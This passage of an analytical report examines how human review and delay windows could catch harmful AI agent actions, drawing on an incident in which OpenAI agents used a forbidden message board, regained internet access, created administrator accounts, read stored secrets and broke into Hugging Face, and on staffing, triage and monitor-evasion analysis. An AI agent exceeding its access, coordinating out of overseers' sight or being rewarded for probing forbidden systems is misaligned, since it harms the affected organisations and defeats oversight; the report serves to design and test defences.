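Wiedermann-Moeller told Reuters that catching the behaviour in May could have prevented the July attack. The events of early July give reason to doubt that. On 5 July OpenAI knew that agents had taken over a server. It removed their access, blocked the routes they had used and reported the security flaw to the server's developer, but three days later agents were on the internet again by another route.

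A better argument for his side is that if OpenAI had investigated the message board properly in May, it could have corrected the training as well as the server. According to OpenAI, the model behind most of the attack went through training while agents could use the board and the forbidden internet access. OpenAI also found that, during one of the training runs that produced this model, agents increasingly probed systems they weren't supposed to touch, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it. By July, the model had already learned these habits.

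This makes noticing an action early more valuable than the damage at the time would suggest. The agent that posted the first message in May did so only to get a file, and a reviewer who looked at that action alone could reasonably have let it go.

### More than anyone could read

Even if somebody had been watching the message board in July, they couldn't have read it all. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Reading the messages and files at ten seconds each would take one person about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks.

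Within a few hours of the board's first message, more than 50 agents had found the board and posted over a thousand messages. Many were strings of abbreviations and task numbers that would mean little to someone who hadn't read the earlier ones.

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. They still had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

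Hugging Face also used AI to work through the agents' actions, and estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. Its first attempt failed because the safeguards on commercial models couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the attack commands. Hugging Face had to switch to an openly available model on its own computers. That setback alone could have used up a delay window of a few hours.

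### What OpenAI and Hugging Face changed

Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder "in minutes, any day of the week". The change suggests that serious alerts didn't always reach someone that quickly before, though the company doesn't describe what happened on the weekend of the attack.

OpenAI made more changes, though several were unfinished when it published its report. It had already been using software to check some agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, mostly agents doing coding work inside the company. It has extended these checks to the training and testing of its most advanced models, and aims to cover every agent with access to tools.

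When the software finds something worrying, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to shut down a test automatically when nobody answers the page.

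These last two changes reverse the default. In June the test continued unless someone decided to stop it, but under the new rules an agent's work stops unless someone can show that it should continue. Once the automatic shutdown is ready, the work will stop even if everyone is asleep.

The rule would have made a large difference on 19 July, when the alert fired at 12:03. If staff had received it half an hour later and spent another half hour failing to rule out an attack, they would have paused the agents at about 13:03. The agents read 956 stored secrets, including keys and login details, at 14:43, and staff only began stopping them at 17:37.

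It is less certain that the rule would have worked on 27 June, because the staff on call had correctly traced the scan to an approved hacking test. Someone in the same position could still call that a false alarm. OpenAI's plan to define in advance which behaviour staff must escalate would help, particularly if the list includes agents communicating when they shouldn't.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying this very attack, so the attack is an easy test for it. OpenAI also doesn't give a false-alarm rate, and frequent false alarms would cause alert fatigue. It plans regular automated tests of whether its controls work, which could reveal alert fatigue if they also measure how people respond.

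Neither company says how many people it has assigned to this work, though meeting a 30-minute target depends on having enough of them. OpenAI's report does cover which teams must take part in a response, and the company promises in it to settle who can order a pause.

### Which delays would have ended before anyone looked?

The table shows whether a delay window on each of these actions would still have been open when people actually noticed the action. For the secrets, it uses the time when staff began stopping the agents, because OpenAI's report doesn't include when somebody first read the alert.

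| Action | Time before someone noticed | 30 minutes | 4 hours | 2 days | 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading OpenAI's secrets | Up to 3 hours | Closed | Open | Open | Open |
| Breaking into Hugging Face (noticed by Hugging Face) | 40 to 58 hours | Closed | Closed | Unclear | Open |
| Creating administrator accounts | 9 days | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Breaking into Hugging Face (noticed by OpenAI) | 9 days | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed |
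| Starting the message board | 2 weeks | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Probing Hugging Face | About 4 months | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed |

In all six cases, a delay of minutes would have ended before anyone noticed the problem. It could still be too short under OpenAI's new targets, which allow up to an hour between the software finding a problem and staff pausing the agents. A two-day delay would have been long enough in one case and possibly a second. A week would have been long enough in both, but not in the other four.

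These comparisons probably understate how useful delays are, because a real delay window would normally come with a notice, and OpenAI's staff responded within hours when they got an alert. But the comparisons are also too optimistic in one way, because a two-day hold on the new administrator accounts would still have been open on 27 June while staff were investigating, and the staff might well have let it run out.

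The notices would also have to be few enough to read. Nobody could review 70,000 messages, but OpenAI's responders removed only 22 administrator accounts that agents had created when they cleaned up on 20 July, and one person could have examined a request for each. The delay would have had to run on a separate system, though, because agents with administrator rights on the server might have been able to switch it off.

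## What staff, tools and notices does a delay on AI actions need?

One person could have examined the 22 administrator accounts that OpenAI's agents created, but only if that person had been assigned the job, received the requests and been able to refuse them. An organisation has to arrange this before the first action enters the queue. Each of the five steps creates a requirement that has a cost.

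| Step | What the delay needs | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | A notice to a named person, who must acknowledge it | BarnBridge's proposal was public for seven days, and nobody opposed it | Interruptions, day and night |
| Reading | Enough reviewers for the number of held actions | The merger agencies' second requests didn't keep up when filings doubled | Salaries |
| Understanding | A screen that shows what the action would do | Reviewers approved fewer harmful requests when they saw more of the facts | Longer reviews, and software to trace effects |
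| Authority | A stop control that the reviewer can use without asking | Bangladesh Bank's staff spent a weekend trying to reach someone who could stop the payments | Some mistaken cancellations |
| Acting in time | A block on the worst actions if nobody responds | Dylann Roof's gun sale went ahead before the examiner had seen the police report | Delays to harmless actions |

### How many reviewers?

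The number of reviewers depends on how many actions arrive and how long each takes to read. Let λ be the number of held actions per hour, *s* the hours needed to review one, and ρ the target utilisation, which is the share of their time on duty that reviewers spend reviewing. Then:

reviewers on duty ≥ λ*s* / ρ

Suppose a company's agents submit 600 held actions a day, or 25 an hour, and each takes six minutes to review. That would keep 2.5 people constantly busy. If the company wants reviewers to be busy only 80% of the time, it needs 3.125 people, which means four on duty. Keeping four people on duty around the clock takes 672 staff hours a week. If each employee has 32 hours a week for reviewing, after holidays, illness and training, the company needs 21 employees.

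Three reviewers could also keep up on average, and would be busy 83% of the time. Whether the fourth is worth paying for depends on the length of the window. If actions arrive at random and reviews vary widely in length, standard queueing theory predicts an average wait of about eight minutes with three reviewers and just over one minute with four. That difference hardly matters in a four-hour window, but in a 30-minute window, about 13% of actions would wait more than 20 minutes with three reviewers, leaving less than ten minutes to read each one. With four reviewers, only 0.2% would wait that long.

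This calculation also leaves out bursts of actions. If a nightly job submits 200 actions at once, they need 20 hours of review. Four people doing nothing else could read 160 of them in four hours, so with a four-hour window the other 40 would go through unread. An attacker could create such a burst to hide one harmful action among harmless ones. The company can limit how many pending actions each agent may have, or stop the clock when the queue grows longer than its staff can read. Stopping the clock delays legitimate work, but it prevents unread actions from being approved automatically.

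Reviewers also need breaks. CASRA (2018), a Swiss aviation security research centre, describes a study of airport baggage screeners whose detection rate began to fall after only ten minutes when the workload was high, by 2% at first and then faster. Reviewers of AI actions may stay accurate for longer, because reading a payment order for six minutes is slower and more varied than looking at one X-ray after another. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks and moving people between tasks, which adds little cost if reviewers have other useful work to do in between.

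They also recommend that reviewers not benefit from the actions they let through. A sales manager whose bonus depends on a discount offer going out today is a poor choice to review it. Reviewers should also sometimes do the underlying work without AI, because somebody who hasn't reconciled an account in two years may no longer recognise a bad reconciliation.

### What triage saves and what it hides

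Few companies will hire 21 people to watch their agents. The alternative is triage, in which software clears most actions and sends people only the ones most likely to matter. If it sends them 30 of the 600 actions a day, and each takes 20 minutes to review because it is difficult, they have ten hours of work a day. One person on duty at a time can easily handle that, but covering all 168 hours of the week still takes six employees at 32 hours each.

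Triage has cut the reading by 83% but the staff by only 71%, because the company now pays reviewers mostly to be present. It could let the night reviewer sleep and page her when an action arrives, as ABC Labs pages its engineers about critical proposals on Reserve. Or it could count only working hours towards the window. Reviewers would then have to handle the week's 210 actions in 40 hours, which takes three people on duty but only four employees. About 80 actions would be waiting on Monday morning and would take all three reviewers nine hours to clear, so the window would have to last at least two working days.

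The more serious problem with triage is that no reviewer sees the harmful actions it clears. Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor, which traces how an agent made each file, on 120 forbidden actions. It flagged 107, missed seven and reported that it lacked the information to judge the other six. If the company sends on only the flagged actions, 89% reach a reviewer. In the same researchers' experiment with people, reviewers using the best prompt refused about 76% of harmful requests. Multiplying the two rates suggests that reviewers would stop about 68% of harmful actions and the remaining third or so would take effect. This is a rough estimate because the rates come from separate tests.

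Sending the six uncertain cases to a person as well would raise the total to about 71%. This would add little review work, because the monitor was uncertain about only two of 120 harmless actions. It would add more in a company with incomplete records, where the monitor would often be uncertain.

Even a better reviewer can't catch harmful actions that triage has cleared, so the company also needs to check a sample of the cleared actions. Our imaginary reviewer has time for this, since the 30 actions take only ten of the day's 24 hours. Checking 12 random actions from the 570 that triage clears would take another four hours. But if triage misses one harmful action a day, the sample will include one only about every seven weeks. An audit of this size would eventually show that triage is failing, but it would prevent almost none of the harm.

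### Can another AI do the first review?

A language model can read 600 actions a day at any hour without getting tired, and it can judge requests that no fixed rule covers. In Yan's experiment, the model that screened requests referred every overreaching action to the user, but the experiment covered one simulated day and nobody tried to fool the model.

Wang and colleagues point out that using one language model to guard another creates a circular dependency. If an email contains hidden instructions that persuade an agent to send money to a new account, the same instructions may persuade an AI reviewer that reads the email. Wang and colleagues cite research in which models trained as judges became much less accurate on material unlike their training data, and conclude that such judges may suit narrow, structured checks better than open-ended ones. They also cite a system in which a language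 model wrote the safety rules in advance but produced only about 71% of the rules needed.

Software that doesn't use a language model can also fail against an attacker. For example, Hossain and colleagues' monitor follows recorded events, and its detection of harm spread over several steps fell from 86% to 75% when they tried attacks adapted to it. Those attacks were fixed in advance, so an attacker who can keep trying might do better.

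A second AI reviewer helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of harmful actions will get past both. If the second misses half of what the first misses, perhaps because both rely on the same underlying model, 5% will. A company can measure this overlap by giving both reviewers the same planted harmful actions and counting how many both miss.

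The company can also limit what the AI reviewer sees and decides. The reviewer should work from recorded facts, such as the recipient and amount of a payment, and treat the agent's own explanation as something to check. It shouldn't be able to clear an irreversible action alone, because the company may lose a database if the reviewer wrongly clears its deletion, but only a few minutes if it refers a harmless action to a person. With these limits, AI review seems worth having as a first filter, because most of the 600 actions would probably go unread without it.

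The AI's verdict can also influence the person who reviews next. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own view before seeing a recommendation. This takes longer, so it probably makes sense only for the most serious actions.

### What should the reviewer see?

A reviewer can't judge a command such as "delete volume 7f3a" without knowing what it would do. The screen should show that the volume holds the live customer database, that 40 businesses use it, and whether a backup exists elsewhere. Hossain and colleagues' best prompt also included the user's original instruction word for word, so reviewers didn't have to remember it, and linked its description of the consequence to the recorded events behind it. Participants answered 82% of comprehension questions correctly with this prompt, compared with 57% with only a short description.

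The better prompt also raised participants' ratings of their workload from about 27 to 43 on a 100-point scale and doubled the time they took to decide. A company that improves its screens may therefore need more reviewers. In the first staffing example, an increase from six minutes to nine would raise the number on duty from four to five and the number of employees from 21 to 27.

Reviewers may believe a clear summary even when it is wrong. Hossain and colleagues propose giving people deliberately false summaries to see whether they notice, but haven't done so yet. They also cite a study in which a display that helped people find agents' errors faster made them overconfident. Just before an action runs, the software should also check that the action still matches what the reviewer saw. This check would have exposed the code swap at Tornado Cash.

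Reviewers should see related actions together, because some harm is visible only across several steps. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all its changes at once. Grouping also saves time, but it could make approving 50 actions without scrutiny as easy as signing 50 denials was for Cigna's doctors. Reviewers should therefore be able to stop a whole group with one click, but not approve it that way.

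The queue should list the most severe actions first and order equally severe ones by how little time they have left. When the queue is long, time may run out on less severe actions before anyone reads them, and the company should count how often that happens.

Staff should be able to stop an action with a single control, on a system the agent can't alter. Using the control should also pause the agent until somebody has looked at what it was trying to do, since an agent that can't delete a database may try to empty it instead. Staff should test stopping actions in advance, because some are dangerous to interrupt. An agent halted halfway through moving customer records between two databases may leave some records in both and others in neither.

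### Notices that somebody has to answer

A notice should go to one named reviewer rather than to a shared mailbox, where everyone can assume that a colleague is dealing with it. The reviewer has to acknowledge the notice. If she doesn't, the software passes it to a second person and then to a manager.

For a four-hour window, each of the three people might have 15 minutes to respond. If each has an 80% chance of doing so, all three will fail to respond 0.8% of the time (0.2³). With 30 actions a day, that would happen about once every four days. It could happen much more often, because the calculation assumes that their absences are unrelated, and a company holiday or a paging service failure would affect all three at once. It helps to choose people in different offices and to have a second way of reaching them.

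An acknowledgement shows that a notice reached someone, but that person may have just silenced the phone and gone back to sleep. The software could ask a question that the reviewer must read the action to answer, a simpler version of the attention challenges for rollup validators. For a payment, it might ask whether the company has paid this account before. Mitchell and colleagues suggest more probing questions, such as what would change the reviewer's mind. People who see a question 30 times a day would probably learn to answer it without thinking, so it is better to save such questions for the few actions that justify them.

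The last resort is to block the action if nobody responds. OpenAI is working on an automatic shutdown of this kind for its tests. The block protects against an absent reviewer without requiring a present one to approve everything:

| Kind of action | A reviewer acknowledges it but makes no decision | Nobody acknowledges it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo, such as renaming a file | Proceeds | Proceeds |
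| Costly to undo, such as changing prices on a website | Proceeds | Blocked |
| Impossible to undo, such as sending money abroad | Blocked | Blocked |

### Does this bring back the approval bottleneck?

A company that blocks unanswered actions in the bottom row of the table has rebuilt the approval queue it was trying to avoid. An agent that tries to send money abroad at 3 a.m. will have to wait for a person, and a long queue of such actions would encourage reviewers to rubber-stamp them again.

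The bottleneck can be kept small. If 20 of the 600 daily actions are irreversible, reviewing each one for 20 minutes takes less than seven hours a day. The other 580 can still proceed without approval. The staff time needed therefore depends mostly on how many actions the company puts in the bottom row.

That makes the classification important, and it is easy to get wrong. Reading a file changes nothing, but if the agent then emails the contents to someone, the disclosure can't be undone. The people who run the agents will also want to classify more actions as easy to undo, since those actions skip the queue, so somebody outside that team should control the list. Undoing a sample of the supposedly reversible actions is a sensible check, because a backup that nobody has restored may not work.

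Blocking by default can also do more harm than allowing the action. If an agent finds a security hole at midnight, waiting until morning to close it may give an attacker eight hours to exploit it. The company could authorise a narrow set of emergency fixes in advance, provided the agent can reverse them and someone reviews them the next day.

### What does EU law require?

The EU's AI Act sets rules for human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. These rules would not normally cover an agent that tidies cloud storage.

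Article 14 applies mainly to the companies that develop these systems, which must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to override or reverse its output and stop it safely. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, developers' instructions should include ways to help overseers decide when to step in, and whether people followed those instructions will matter if the system causes harm.

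Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. An employer would not comply if it gave the job to a trainee who wasn't allowed to overrule the software.

Together, the two articles cover understanding and authority fairly well. They cover noticing and time much less, since they don't set a number of reviewers, a deadline for responding or a default for when nobody responds. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticize such rules in general for listing what overseers must be able to do but rarely considering whether they realistically can.

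The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for listed purposes such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety laws already cover.

### What airports learned from planted threats

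Written duties and staffing plans don't show whether reviewers catch anything. Airports have long tested their screeners with threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine occasionally adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. When the screener presses the alarm button, the machine immediately shows whether the threat was planted. In Europe, screeners who catch too few of the planted images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

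In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined nearly 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 screeners at one European airport took over four years. They checked the scores against covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more planted images also caught more real items. A screener who scored one standard deviation higher than another (a typical gap) had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

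Screeners caught 79% of the real items, though, a lower rate than for the planted images, so a team that stops 90% of planted actions may stop a smaller share of real ones. One reason may be that some planted images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners judged 34% of a sample of images to have visible flaws or to show something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of images of bags. *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found flaws in one image in six, but the flaws had only a small effect on detection.

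For AI actions, the best planted cases are probably real ones with a single detail changed, such as the account number on a genuine invoice. They also need replacing regularly. Buser and colleagues found that detection rates at the airport they studied rose over the four years, but they couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or had learned to recognize the images.

Planted threats may also improve performance, as short periods of frequent targets did in Wolfe's experiments. When Wolfe's team tried this with airport screeners, the benefit carried over after weapons became rare again, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. A reviewer could therefore start a shift with a short practice queue full of harmful actions.

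Judging individual reviewers takes more tests than a small team can run. Buser and colleagues' airport screeners needed, on average, about 125 tests each before 70% of the variation in their scores reflected real differences in skill, which is enough to compare groups. They recommend at least 80% before a score affects anyone's job, and reaching that level took about 214 tests. The airport planted a threat in 2.9% of bags. At that rate, a queue of 30 actions a day would give six reviewers less than one test a day to share, and each would need more than two years to reach 125. The company could plant more tests, but it should still expect to have enough results to assess the team long before it can assess any one reviewer.

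### A test that an operator can run

The operator prepares 40 realistic harmful actions. Over about two months, it submits 20 at random times during office hours and 20 at weekends and on public holidays. Few people should know the timing, and none of the reviewers on duty should.

Planted test actions should enter where the agents' own requests do, before triage. If the operator puts them directly into the reviewers' queue, the test will miss every failure of the triage software. A separate safeguard must cancel any planted action just before it would take effect. Reviewers should not learn whether an action was planted until their decision is final. Buser and colleagues warn that when the machine tells screeners a suspected threat wasn't planted, they may assume the bag is safe. A reviewer could make the same mistake about a payment.

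For each action, the operator records how far it got. The results might look like this:

| | Office hours | Weekends and holidays |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions planted | 20 | 20 |
| Sent on by triage | 19 | 18 |
| Acknowledged by a reviewer | 19 | 9 |
| Stopped by a reviewer in time | 18 | 8 |

Each column covers only 20 tests, so the true rate of stopping harmful actions could be from about 68% to 99% in office hours and from about 19% to 64% at weekends. But these ranges don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

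The table also shows where to spend money. At weekends, reviewers stopped eight of the nine actions they acknowledged, so clearer screens would achieve little. Another nine reached the queue but nobody answered them. If unanswered actions were allowed to proceed, 12 of the 20 would have taken effect. Blocking them would have reduced that to three, two of which triage had cleared. But it would also have delayed every harmless action that nobody answered on those days, so the operator may still decide to pay for better weekend cover.

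The operator should count the harmless actions that reviewers cancelled during the same two months, because otherwise a team that cancelled everything would get a perfect score.
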